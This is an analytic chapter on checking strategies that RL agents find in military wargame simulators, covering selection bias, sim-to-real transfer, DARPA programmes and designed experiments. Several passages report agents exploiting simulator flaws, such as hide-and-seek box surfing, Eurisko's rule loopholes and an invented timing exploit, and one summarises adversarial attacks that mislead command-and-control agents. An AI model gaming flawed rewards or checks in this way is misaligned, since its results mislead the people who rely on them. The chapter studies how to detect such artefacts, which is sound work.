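Suppose an analyst has done all this, and a plan has won 66 per cent of 10,000 simulated battles on reserved seeds. The margin of error is about one percentage point, yet the plan may still have no more than an even chance of winning a real battle.

The measured value of any strategy has three parts:

measured value = true value + model error + sampling noise.

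A strategy's true value is its average result in the real world. Model error is the difference between its average result in the simulator and that true value, and sampling noise is the chance variation from the particular battles simulated. Choosing the strategy with the highest measured value favours strategies whose model error and sampling noise are both large and positive. Rerunning a strategy with new seeds changes the sampling noise but not the model error.

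The table shows the size of the effect for 200 hypothetical plans that would each win half their battles in the real world. The simulator overrates some and underrates others, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The results are averages for the plan that does best in the search.

| Battles per plan in the search | Win rate in the search | Win rate on fresh seeds | Win rate in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
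| 30 | 80% | 59% | 50% |
| 300 | 68% | 65% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 66% | 50% |

Running more battles per plan makes the search result less exaggerated, but it increases the model error of the chosen plan from 9 points to 16. With 30 battles per plan, a plan with a small model error often comes out on top by luck, but with 10,000 the winner is almost always one of the plans that the simulator overrates most.

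RL training resembles the bottom row. Luck in individual battles largely cancels out over thousands of updates, but a flaw such as the gun's once-a-turn check rewards the dash in every battle where the agent tries it.

Selection favours good plans as well. If the true win rates of the 200 plans also varied with a standard deviation of 6 points, about half of the best plan's lead in a long search would be real, and the search would be well worth doing. But that share depends on how large the model errors are compared with the real differences between plans, which cannot be estimated from one simulator's win rates alone. Testing the plan in a second simulator with different errors gives some indication.

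*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large the effect can be outside military work. Several countries use statistical models to send refugees to the cities where they seem most likely to find jobs, and published studies estimate employment gains of 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem in which no assignment could do better than chance. Using the usual method, they still estimated gains of around 60 per cent, and they got similar results when they repeated the analysis.

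They also explain why more data may not help, using an example that translates easily into military terms. Suppose the value of an advance rises steadily with its speed, up to 10 points at 90 per cent of full speed, then falls to zero at full speed because the columns outrun their fuel. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data will predict 9.5 points at full speed instead of zero. Splitting the data and fitting a second line as a check gives the same line. The model is accurate at most speeds, but the optimiser picks full speed, where the model's error is largest.

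Bastani and colleagues surveyed 55 management studies and found that 53 relied on a model to evaluate the decisions they recommended. Of those 53, 35 used the same model that had produced the decisions. Testing a strategy on new random seeds in the simulator that trained it is the same practice. Bastani and colleagues prefer to use real outcomes from cases where people received different treatments at random. Armed forces have no such records because nobody assigns battle plans at random.

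### Simulation optimisation bias in robot learning

Robotics researchers face a similar problem, and some have tried to measure part of it. They often train a robot's policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different masses, friction or delays, a method called domain randomisation. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimisation bias as

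b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ)],

where θ stands for the policy's settings, J is its score in a randomly drawn version of the simulator, and Ĵₙ is its average score over the n versions used in training. Each maximum is over all possible settings. The left-hand term is the score of the policy that best fits the n versions at hand. The right-hand term is the best score any policy could average over every version the designer allows. The difference is never negative. It is the optimizer's curse again, with versions of the simulator in place of battles.

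Nobody can run every version, so Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far a policy falls short of the best one available. They train a candidate policy on one set of versions, then train several reference policies, each starting from the candidate and using its own new set. They run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference policy's set, with the same seeds, and record how much better the reference policy does. A large gap means the candidate has adapted too closely to the versions it trained on. They compute an upper confidence bound from these gaps and, if it is too high, start again with more versions.

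The method was tested on two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The upper bound generally fell as the number of versions increased. Policies trained on a single version succeeded in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in every pole trial and all but two ball trials. Most policies trained with domain randomisation worked on the real machines without further training.

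That is good evidence for varying the simulator during training, but weaker evidence for the bias estimate, because a rival method that used randomisation without the estimate also transferred in most cases. All the policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the real plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear, which their simulator did not represent.

The gear illustrates the main limit of the method. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes the real system lies within the range of versions the designer chose, and that nobody can guarantee this. The later review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) adds that researchers rarely discuss the details of their randomisation, although these are crucial.

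For the hill, a designer might vary the gun's accuracy, the platoons' speed and the thickness of the wood. If every version checks the gun's line of sight only at the end of a turn, the dash across open ground will work in all of them. The reference policies will use it too, so the estimated bias will be small.

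## Errors and omissions in the simulator

Running the simulator with new random seeds cannot expose an error that it repeats in every battle, so premise 2 needs a different test. Analysts have to find out why a plan wins and then check whether that cause exists in the real world.

### Flaws that agents exploit

Coding errors are the easiest flaws to recognise, because they can be confirmed by checking the program's behaviour against its specification, without battlefield data. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, for example, armoured vehicles crossed terrain that was meant to be impassable.

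Other code works as written but leaves out a condition that nobody thought of. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place away from the shelters. The seekers then used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the floor, and any box an agent held moved with it.

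A flaw in the simulator can shape even a strategy that doesn't exploit it. The hiders responded to the seekers' box riding by locking every box before the seekers could move. This stopped the riding, but the flaw remained, and the hiders were now spending their preparation time defending against an attack that real physics would not allow.

A process missing from the simulator matters most when it would have limited the agent's actions. Suppose a real artillery battery carries 200 shells and the next delivery is six hours away. If the simulator does not count shells, the agent can fire 1,000 at one ridge and then capture it with little resistance. If the simulator does not model fatigue, the agent's soldiers can attack for three days without a pause.

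The simulator's limits in space and time are also artificial. A column that moves along the edge of the map has one flank that nobody can attack. An agent can expend its whole reserve on the last turn because the simulator doesn't model what happens afterward. In some versions of hide-and-seek that had no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it indefinitely.

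A simulator with coarse time steps does not check what happens between updates. If it updates once a minute, a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres between updates. If a lookout watches a strip of open ground 300 metres wide, a vehicle that crosses at a random moment has a 60 per cent chance of being on the strip at an update, when the lookout can see it. An agent can learn to time the crossing so that the vehicle is just short of the strip at one update and 200 metres past it at the next, and the lookout never sees it. The dash across open ground in the battle for the hill works the same way.

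Combat tables become unreliable when a battle moves outside the range of their data. Simulators often look up the chance of a hit in a table based on firing trials. If the trials stopped at 1,500 metres and the agent fights at 2,200, the program has to guess the chance, perhaps by repeating the last entry or extending the trend. The agent is not told that this is a guess, and training will move the battle to wherever the guess favours its side.

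### Eurisko's fleets

The most famous case of a program beating a wargame by exploiting its rules predates modern RL. In 1981 Douglas Lenat of Stanford University entered a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame, with a fleet designed by his program Eurisko. According to Lenat's own account in *EURISKO* (1983), each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships and chose about 50 features for each ship, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko altered a fleet, fought the new version against the old one in simulation, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules of thumb to guide the next changes.

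Most players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had reached much the same answer with a mathematical model of their own rules. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. Lenat gives these numbers for a typical battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
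|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko's fleet defeated the opponent in a fifth exchange. It lost about 50 ships and destroyed 20, but the two sides had equal budgets and each enemy ship had cost roughly five times as much. The fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Lenat won again with a different fleet designed by Eurisko.

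Retellings have simplified the story. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg present the wins as Eurisko's and say the organisers threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered again. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. About every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. The report of the threat also comes from Lenat, whom Johnson (1984) interviewed for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. In that version, the organisers would end the tournaments if he entered and won. In his 1983 paper, Lenat was still looking forward to competing that July, though the organisers may have approached him after he wrote it.

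Lenat also wrote that the 1981 win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction of the events, lists three national tournaments that year, with three winners and no play-off. According to Lenat's paper, second place in 1981 went to a similar, less extreme fleet, so at least one other entrant had apparently reached much the same idea without Eurisko.

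Several of the fleet's advantages came from quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit. Most ships carried a single laser because the damage rules let it absorb hits meant for more useful weapons. *Note to Self* adds that the missile batteries never ran out of ammunition. In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum thread begun by collins355, players point out that the main ships belonged to the largest size class that was not easier to hit.

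The strangest quirk let a single ship hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew, repaired itself and came back. During one simulated battle, a tiny, agile lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it, so Eurisko included such a ship in the fleet to play this role if the battle went badly. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

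The tournament omitted the effect of losses on later battles. The organisers restored the winner's fleet to full strength after each battle, so a winner that lost half its ships was no weaker in the next one. An admiral who had to fight again the following week would have to consider the loss of those 50 ships.

Eurisko's discoveries showed that Traveller's designers had misjudged their own rules, and the designers accepted this by rewriting them. The discoveries are weak evidence about navies, as Lenat acknowledges. He describes them as loopholes and expects little in them to apply to real ship design.

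The argument against large guns may still interest a naval planner. A gun that can destroy a giant ship with one shot is wasted on a small one, and 20 such guns cannot sink 96 ships quickly. This reasoning does not depend on the crew rule or the repair rule. It also survived one change of rules, since the 1982 fleet again carried no large weapons, although they had become much cheaper. The preference for armour did not survive that change. The 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. A planner could reasonably ask whether many cheap ships would beat a few expensive ones for the same money, but would need data on real hulls, weapons and crews to answer.

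### Tracing a win to its cause

Analysts can deliberately repair the rules and let the program search again, as the Traveller organisers roughly did. The decoy from the battle for the hill is an invented example. The first platoon halts far down the road on turn 3, and the second leaves the wood on turn 11 and takes the hill on turn 12. Suppose this plan averages 8.7 points over many seeds, against 4.6 for sending both platoons through the wood. For simplicity, the gun never misses a platoon leaving the wood, and the second platoon keeps advancing whatever happens to the first.

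The analyst first replays one win with the same policy and seed, recording every shot, position and random number. The record shows that all nine shots at the distant platoon missed.

The analyst next looks for the smallest set of events that produces the win, changing one event at a time and rerunning the battle. Blue still wins if the distant platoon never fires back or if the other platoon takes a slightly different path through the trees. If the distant platoon never appears, Blue loses a platoon. If one of the first eight shots hits, the gun is free to fire at the wood and Blue loses both platoons. The win depends only on the gun continuing to fire at the distant platoon and continuing to miss.

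Changing one feature of the simulator at a time also protects against plausible but wrong explanations. Ships with energy guns kept losing, and Lenat's program inferred that a weapon unable to hit at long range is not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought the rule was sensible but the explanation wrong. Energy guns failed mainly because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. Rerunning the simulation without armour, but with the same weapon ranges, would have distinguished the two explanations.

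The analyst then traces each of the two events to its source. The gun keeps firing at the distant platoon because of a line in Red's orders. A commander could change that line, so this event belongs to the question of how an opponent adapts. The misses come from the combat table, which puts the chance of destroying a platoon in one turn at 95 per cent at 500 metres, 55 at 1,000 and 15 at 1,500, where the firing trials ended. Beyond that range, the program extends the straight line through these values, which falls below zero at about 1,700 metres. The program replaces every negative value with 0.1 per cent, so that is the chance it uses for the decoy at 2,200 metres.

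A number that came from a straight line has to be checked against real-world evidence. Suppose army records of this gun firing at that distance give a chance of about 5 per cent a turn. The analyst puts 5 per cent in the table and first reruns the old policy without retraining it. The distant platoon now survives the first eight shots in only 66 per cent of battles (0.95⁸). In most of the others Blue loses everything, and the average score falls to 2.6.

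That result rules out the plan as the agent first learned it, but the idea behind it may work in another form. Retraining the agent in the repaired simulator tests this. The agent learns to keep the first platoon behind a bend in the road until turn 10 and to reveal it just before the other platoon leaves the wood, so the gun gets two shots at the first platoon instead of nine.

| Plan | Average score, original table | Average score, repaired table |
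|---|---|---|
| Both platoons through the wood | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Decoy in view from turn 3 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Decoy in view from turn 10 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

With the original table, waiting gained the agent only about a tenth of a point, so it had little incentive to learn to wait. The repair removed the original plan's advantage, and the agent then found a better plan, which an officer would recognise as timing a diversion to match the assault. If the retrained agent had found nothing better than the route through the wood, the analyst could reasonably have treated the decoy's whole advantage as an artefact.

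One retraining run is not enough to support that conclusion, because it can miss a good plan by chance. The agent may also find another flaw, as Eurisko did in 1982, and then the analyst has to start again from a new replay.

Omissions are harder to trace than errors because no line of code contains them. Someone who knows the equipment can also use the short list of necessary events to find omissions, by asking what would affect each event in reality and whether the simulator includes it. In the original plan, a platoon stands in plain view for nine turns. A real gun crew would probably report it by radio, and mortars might open fire. If the simulator has no radios or mortars, the analyst has found an omission.

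### Searching for flaws on purpose

Tracing is slow when a simulator has thousands of table entries, but some research on computer games could help. In 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency started a programme called Gamebreaker to develop methods that could measure the balance of a commercial video game and then upset it (DARPA 2020). The programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped to use the same algorithms later on the Defense Department's own simulated wargames.

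DARPA's call for proposals, *Gamebreaker*, defines a balanced game as one in which players of equal skill each win about half the time. Teams had to identify the features that most affected this balance and recommend the smallest rule change that would destroy it. They were therefore searching for rules that would favour one side, rather than for a better strategy under fixed rules, as an RL agent normally does. To discourage absurd solutions, DARPA planned to supply some rule changes and have the teams predict their effects. Each team also had to try its method on a second game. Defense Daily (2020) reported that nine teams received $1 million each for 18 months of work.

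In *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, Avila, Fonoberova, Javorsek and colleagues (2021) studied a small *StarCraft II* battle between two kinds of unit, Marines and Roaches. They varied the health and attack strength of each by up to 50 per cent and played ten games at each of 601 settings. The results were most sensitive to the Marines' attack strength, and the other three numbers seemed to make little difference. This agrees with players' familiar tactic of upgrading the Marines' attack early.

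Someone checking a military simulator could use that kind of result to decide which table entries to compare with real data first. But Avila and colleagues used the same pre-trained agents at every setting and assumed that the two sides stayed about equally skilled. An agent retrained at each setting might have found a use for a number that seemed unimportant. The researchers also checked their simplified mathematical model of the game against the data they had used to train it, which is a lenient test.

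*Toward Automated Game Balance* starts with an unbalanced version of microRTS, a simple strategy game for AI research, and uses a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributes to one side's predicted chance of winning. It then adjusts the important features to restore balance. A military analyst can use SHAP in the same way to find influential features in a simulator, but should not adjust them to achieve balance, because real forces are seldom equal. Corrected values have to come from trials or records, even if they make the battle one-sided.

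In *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save the Real World* (2020), Nextgov columnist John Breeden doubted that one program could break many different games. He argued that players soon find any serious flaw in a commercial game and the developers repair it. A military simulator has far fewer users, so its flaws may last longer, which strengthens the case for an automated search. DARPA's page on Gamebreaker now lists the programme as complete but gives no results. The *StarCraft II* study provides useful evidence about a small game but doesn't show whether the approach works on a large military simulation.

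Flaws can also make a wargame fail when people are playing against the agent. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy* (Rood, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, examines how an intelligent agent playing the opposing force can cause such a failure. Wargame designers call the causes of these failures pathologies, which the Atlantic Council describes as characteristics that stop a game from meeting its designer's objectives.

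An agent can spoil a training game by winning. Most of Eurisko's opponents gave up within minutes, and a staff facing such an opponent would lose its practice or learn to counter a trick that no enemy could use. An agent that plays badly also spoils the game, because the staff gets no serious opposition. Rood compared an ordinary RL agent with a hierarchy in which higher-level agents direct lower-level ones, and the hierarchy did not perform well enough for large wargames. Rood's thesis proposes that any AI for wargaming should go through the Defense Department's process of verification, validation and accreditation. Verification means checking that the software matches its specification, validation means checking that it represents the world well enough for a stated use, and accreditation is an authority's approval for that use.

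### Repairs that favour the expected answer

Checking for errors can itself introduce bias. Analysts look for a bug when an agent sends tanks through a swamp, but they may accept the result without opening the replay when it attacks from the direction the manual recommends. Over time, they will remove the flaws that help unfamiliar plans and keep those that help familiar ones, so the simulator's results will match doctrine more and more closely.

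Lenat says the Traveller organisers were chagrined that Eurisko's bizarre fleet had won, and they removed the loopholes it had used. Other loopholes remained, and Eurisko found them the following year.

Auditing only the surprising plans can leave the expected ones less reliable. Suppose an agent produces 100 winning plans, 50 expected and 50 surprising, and a fifth of each group depends on a simulator flaw. If an audit of the surprising plans catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones, analysts keep 42 surprising plans, of which 2 are flawed, and all 50 expected plans, of which 10 are flawed. The expected plans are then about four times as likely to be flawed. Even if half the surprising plans had been flawed at the start, 5 of the 30 left after the audit would be flawed, which is still a slightly lower rate than among the expected plans.

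The remedy is to put expected and surprising wins through the same procedure, from the replay to the retraining. Comparing an old plan with a new one requires this anyway, because simulator errors can hide real weaknesses in the old plan as well as create false ones. If a full audit of every win is impractical, analysts can audit a random sample from both groups. They can also settle each disputed table entry from outside evidence before anyone sees which plan the change would help, and rerun every plan after each repair. An analyst who had corrected the gun's table and tested only the original decoy would have gone back to sending both platoons through the wood.

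## Changing the assumptions and changing the simulator

Even after the analyst repairs the gun's combat table, the battle for the hill depends on inputs that nobody knows exactly. According to army records, the chance of hitting the distant decoy platoon is about 5 per cent a turn, but it might be 12 per cent for a rested crew in good light. Premise 3 is that a strategy's advantage holds across plausible values of such inputs, and in other models of the same battle.

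### Parameter sweeps

In a parameter sweep, an analyst changes one input in steps, reruns the battle many times at each step and records the average score. Here the analyst tests the plan the agent found after the repair, in which the first platoon shows itself on turn 10, just before the second leaves the wood. This plan averages 7.7 points when the gun's chance of a hit is 5 per cent a turn, 6.2 at 12 per cent and 2.6 at 30 per cent. Sending both platoons through the wood scores 4.6 at every step, because the gun then fires only at short range. The two plans score the same when the chance of a hit is about 20 per cent.

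The finding has now narrowed from "the decoy works" to "the decoy beats the simpler plan only while the gun hits less than one time in five at 2,200 metres". An analyst could test the northern route that Park and colleagues' agent found in OpSim in the same way, raising the range of Red's sensors one kilometre at a time until Red detected the tanks. If that happened at six kilometres, the claim would be that the route works only while Red's sensor range is below six kilometres, and an intelligence staff could try to find out whether it is.

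Changing one input at a time can miss a combination that defeats a plan. Suppose mud holds the second platoon in the wood for three extra turns, and the first platoon has no radio contact with it. The first platoon still shows itself on turn 10, so the gun gets five shots at it instead of two.

| Chance of a hit per turn | Extra turns in the wood | Late decoy | Both through the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
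| 5% | 0 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 12% | 0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 12% | 3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The decoy stays ahead with either better shooting or mud alone. The two changes together put it more than three points behind, because extra shots do more harm when each is more likely to hit. Statisticians call this an interaction. Sanchez (2021), in *Data Farming*, calls one-factor-at-a-time experiments bad designs because they can't reveal interactions. For the decoy to stay ahead, the gun's chance of a hit must be below about 20 per cent if the wood is dry, 11 per cent if mud causes a one-turn delay and 6 per cent if the delay is three turns.

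### Designed experiments

Two inputs with two values each have four combinations, while seven inputs with 17 values each have about 410 million. A designed experiment uses a small set of these combinations, chosen so that an analyst can still separate the effects of the inputs.

One common design is the Latin hypercube, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are combinations to run and uses each slice once. If the slices are combined carelessly, accurate guns might always appear with deep mud, and an analyst could not tell which of the two had hurt Blue. Sanchez, who works at the US Naval Postgraduate School, recommends "nearly orthogonal" versions, which keep the correlation between any two inputs below 0.05. The smallest covers seven inputs in 17 combinations, and another covers 100 inputs in 512. Running 17 combinations with 30 seeds each takes 510 battles, or about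 ten minutes at Park and colleagues' training speed. Seventeen combinations sample seven inputs only sparsely, so this design suits a first look, and an analyst can add further sets of combinations later.

The analyst then fits a metamodel, a simple model that predicts the simulator's results from its inputs. A partition tree is an easy kind to read. It splits the results at the input and value that best separate good from bad, then splits each group again. A tree for the decoy might split first at a hit chance of 11 per cent and then, among guns that hit more often, at one turn of mud. A planner can read each branch as a conditional finding.

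Such experiments also reveal faults in the simulator. Sanchez describes one in which the simulation sometimes failed to run when the experiment varied 30 inputs that the simulation's users had previously left alone. With a few splits, a decision tree traced the failures to two inputs that together could overflow a buffer, a fixed area of the computer's memory.

*Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch Based on Beyond Visual Range* (2022) describes a simulated air combat experiment on a realistic scale. It used a Latin hypercube of 240 input combinations with 30 seeds each, for a total of 7,200 engagements. Both sides' aircraft flew at between 27,500 and 42,500 feet and between 0.9 and 1.5 times the speed of sound. In every run, a missile from either side that came within ten metres of its target had a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. Anything learned from the experiment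 is therefore conditional on that figure, which does not appear among the inputs that varied.

### Data farming

Data farming uses designed experiments to generate large sets of results from a simulator. It began in military simulation. *AsaPy* (2023), which describes a software library for analysing aerospace simulations, lists three goals for data farming: understanding the model and the system it imitates, finding decisions that hold up under many conditions, and comparing the merits of different decisions.

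*Operational Planning Decision Support using Multi-Dimensional Data Farming* (Åkesson, Amyot-Bourgeois and colleagues) divides the work into four steps: creating a scenario, choosing the inputs and their ranges, running the simulator, and analysing and displaying the results. Analysts usually return to an earlier step because of what they learn. Sanchez suggests having everyone involved write down beforehand which inputs they expect to matter most, so that nobody can claim afterwards to have expected a surprising result. Such a result should lead them either to fix a bug or to revise their intuition.

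Sanchez also sorts inputs into three kinds. The commander controls decision factors, such as the turn on which the decoy appears. Noise factors, such as mud and the skill of the enemy crew, are impossible or impractical to control. Artificial factors, such as the seed and the length of a turn, exist only in the simulator. A good plan sets the decision factors so that the result stays acceptable across the noise factors, even if another setting would do better under particular conditions. An advantage that changes with an artificial factor is suspect. For example, halving the length of a turn would expose the dash across open ground.

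Åkesson and colleagues, a NATO research group, tried using data farming to revise a plan at a military exercise in 2024. In their scenario, a country called Green was guarding a border while its enemy, Red, sent migrants across it to draw Green's forces away from a wider campaign. Green's first plan assumed that the migrants would walk, but news then arrived that Red would give them fat-tyred bicycles. Modellers in Canada were to change the simulation, and analysts in Germany were to rerun it for a planner in Finland, who needed a new allocation of patrols, drones and fences. The team could not establish a direct link to Canada and had to transfer the data separately, but the planner got an updated plan.

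They compared two ways of choosing the runs. The traditional way spreads them evenly over the inputs, for example in 200 combinations. The other, Bayesian optimisation, starts with a few runs and uses a statistical model of the results to choose each further one, favouring inputs where the model predicts good results or its predictions are uncertain. Bayesian optimisation was faster and found a better allocation. It is less suited to establishing where a plan stops working, because it concentrates its runs near the best results. However, an analyst can instead use it to search for the plausible conditions under which a plan does worst.

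The share of combinations in which a plan wins depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so it is not the probability that the plan will win. Suppose the decoy wins in 80 per cent of combinations when the gun's accuracy ranges up to 20 per cent. If the range had gone up to 40 per cent, the share would have been lower, although nothing about the real hill would have changed. The boundary between winning and losing does not depend on the chosen ranges in this way, so it is the better result to report.

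### Randomised training and brittle networks

Changing the conditions during training, which robotics researchers call domain randomisation, produces a different policy. A team that does this still needs to change the conditions afterwards to see where the finished policy or plan stops working.

Suppose an agent trains on the four conditions in the table above in equal proportions and cannot tell which one it faces. The late decoy averages 5.0 points across the four and the wood 4.45, so training favours the decoy. The resulting policy does badly in mud against a good gun, even though it has trained there, because its successes in the other conditions outweigh that result. Only testing each condition separately would show this weakness.

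If the agent can see the mud, it may learn to use the decoy on dry days and the wood on wet ones. Its results will then look good in all weather, although the decoy itself works only in some conditions. To test the decoy itself, an analyst has to write it down as fixed orders and run those orders in every condition.

Fixed orders also help analysts tell whether the network or the plan is brittle. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* tested agents in the *StarCraft II* version of Tiger Claw and in a second battle, set around Fort Irwin, where Blue had to defend. The researchers, from Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, assumed that an enemy could tamper with the agent's picture of the battlefield before it reached the agent. They designed the changes to mislead that particular network while being too small for a person to notice.

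In most cases the agent's typical score fell steeply even after very small changes. Blue's troops wavered around one spot or headed for areas with no enemy. Its aviation units, which it needed to win Tiger Claw, ended the battle with 2 per cent of their health. Yet the ground, the weapons and Red's fixed plan had not changed. An officer following the agent's original plan would have seen nearly the same map and could have given the same orders. The failure is good evidence against letting the network command troops, but little evidence about whether the plan would work.

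Partly trained agents withstood the tampering better than fully trained ones, apparently because small changes to the input hardly affected their actions. They also scored lower without tampering. An agent that sends its tanks up the same road whatever it observes is unaffected by false reports, so this kind of robustness is not evidence of a good plan.

An analyst can tell the two kinds of brittleness apart by running the policy and the written plan side by side. The network is brittle if only the policy fails when its observations change slightly, while the plan is brittle if both fail when the gun is more accurate or the mud is deeper. Some cases are mixed because some plans depend on accurate information. For example, a written order to show the decoy when the other platoon reaches the edge of the wood will fail if that platoon's position is misreported, whoever carries out the order.

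### SCEPTER

Designed experiments vary the inputs to one simulator, whereas DARPA's Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER) programme moves plans from one kind of simulator to another as part of the search. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER* page, agents look for new courses of action in simplified models that run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time with up to 10,000 agents. A few of the best plans then go to trusted, high-fidelity simulators and to people for review.

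The two stages are needed because the simulators differ so much in speed. A 30-day campaign takes between 26 seconds and about four minutes in the fast models. If a detailed simulator ran ten times faster than real time, the same campaign would take three days, and testing five plans with 30 seeds each would take 450 days of computing. That is too slow for a search, but an organisation with enough computers could check five plans.

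DARPA lists several ways to make the models fast, including restricting interactions to units that are close together, dividing the agents into small groups, and replacing nonlinear relationships with linear ones. Each makes an assumption about war that a search can exploit. Restricting interactions to neighbours leaves out a missile fired from 300 kilometres away. Linear relationships can allow an advance that outruns its fuel, the kind of example Bastani and colleagues give.

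Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* describes the methods of the three organisations DARPA hired for the first phase. Charles River Analytics combines machine learning with human experts' rules of thumb, which narrow the options, much as a driver considers turning left or right and ignores the angles in between. Parallax Advanced Research has experts draw a battle as a flowchart of events and choices, which a program then explores quickly. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Parallax Awarded DARPA Analytic Engine R&D Contract*, Parallax received $4.4 million and is adapting SCAMP, its existing simulator of how people make decisions.

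BAE Systems, the third, runs existing military simulators and trains a simpler model on their output. Marco Pravia, a scientist at the company, told Breaking Defense that human experts have to judge which details the simpler model can leave out. In a later project, DARPA (2025) asked for similar "reduced-order" models that run faster than real time "with bounded error".

A bound on the fast model's error is useful if it holds for every plan the search can reach. Suppose the fast model scores every plan within 2 points of the detailed simulator's score. The fast model's top plan can then be at most 4 points worse than the best plan when both are scored in the detailed simulator, because the fast model may score its own top plan 2 points too high and the best plan 2 points too low. But the bound covers only the difference between the two models. If the detailed simulator gives Red's radar half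 its real range, a fast model that matches it perfectly will have the same error.

The second stage can catch plans that won only because the fast model left something out, but it can't recover good plans that the fast model scored badly, because it never receives them. For example, a plan that depends on an undefended culvert will not appear if the fast model has no culverts. Sending a few randomly chosen plans to the detailed simulator along with the best ones would help estimate how many good plans the first stage discards. DARPA's public description mentions sending only the best performers.

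Charles River has published the most informative results. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) is a conference paper on the company's approach. Its first author, Michael Harradon, explained that approach to Breaking Defense, although the paper's abstract does not mention SCEPTER. The paper extends *StarCraft II* with sea, undersea and support functions, and builds expert knowledge into the agent's policy to reduce its choices. It reports that people can interpret the resulting plans. Its simplified model ran about 10,000 times faster than real time, which supports DARPA's claim about speed but does not show whether such plans keep their advantage in a detailed military simulator. That question matters more for premise 3.

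The programme was to last three years, in two phases. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to tackle computer-generated battle planning that sets up military engagements* said that the first phase would take 18 months and the second would be classified. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* reported that BAE won $8.3 million for the first phase in September 2022 and later $12 million for the second. The second phase involves continually reassessing war plans as a campaign changes and looking for weaknesses in them. DARPA planned to spend $39 million in all. On that timetable, SCEPTER should have ended in 2025, but in mid-2026 DARPA's page still described it in the present tense and listed no results, perhaps because the second phase is classified.

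### DISCORD

DARPA has started a related programme, Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (*DISCORD*, 2026). It invited proposals on 15 May 2026, with a deadline of 9 July. The programme aims to combine live sensor data with high-fidelity simulation to produce tactics quickly and revise them as conditions change. According to the notice reproduced by FedOps, it will last 24 months, in two equal phases, and involve several teams. It carries out part of Ender's Foundry, a Department of War project to speed up simulation with AI and shorten the loop between developing simulations and using them in operations.

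DISCORD is meant to offer commanders a range of strategies instead of a single best one, which fits the idea of conditional findings. If one plan works only on dry ground and another only while Red's sensors have a short range, a commander could use live data to check which condition holds that day. Live data can correct inputs such as the state of the ground, but it will not by itself correct a simulator that misrepresents how tanks move over that ground. With proposals due only in July, the programme is unlikely to have shown yet how well any of this works.

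### When two simulators agree

Moving a strategy to a second simulator tests assumptions that a parameter sweep can't, because each simulator represents detection, movement and damage differently. The policy usually can't run in the second simulator because its network only accepts observations in the first simulator's format, so an analyst writes the strategy out as orders. If the strategy fails there, the analyst first checks whether the orders reproduced it properly. A more demanding test is to train an agent from scratch in the second simulator and see whether it finds the same strategy.

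How much agreement proves depends on how often the second simulator repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose an analyst thinks a surprising advantage has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and the second simulator reproduces 90 per cent of real advantages. Let r be the share of artefacts that it also reproduces. If the two simulators agree, the chance that the advantage is real becomes

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × r).

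| Share of artefacts that recur (r) | Chance it is real if the simulators agree | Chance it is real if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 70% | 36% | 12.5% |

Agreement more than doubles the analyst's confidence when r is 20 per cent, but adds only six points when r is 70 per cent. The smaller gain would hardly justify the cost of a second simulator if agreement were the only useful result. Disagreement is informative in both cases, so even a simulator very similar to the first is worth trying as a way to reject strategies.

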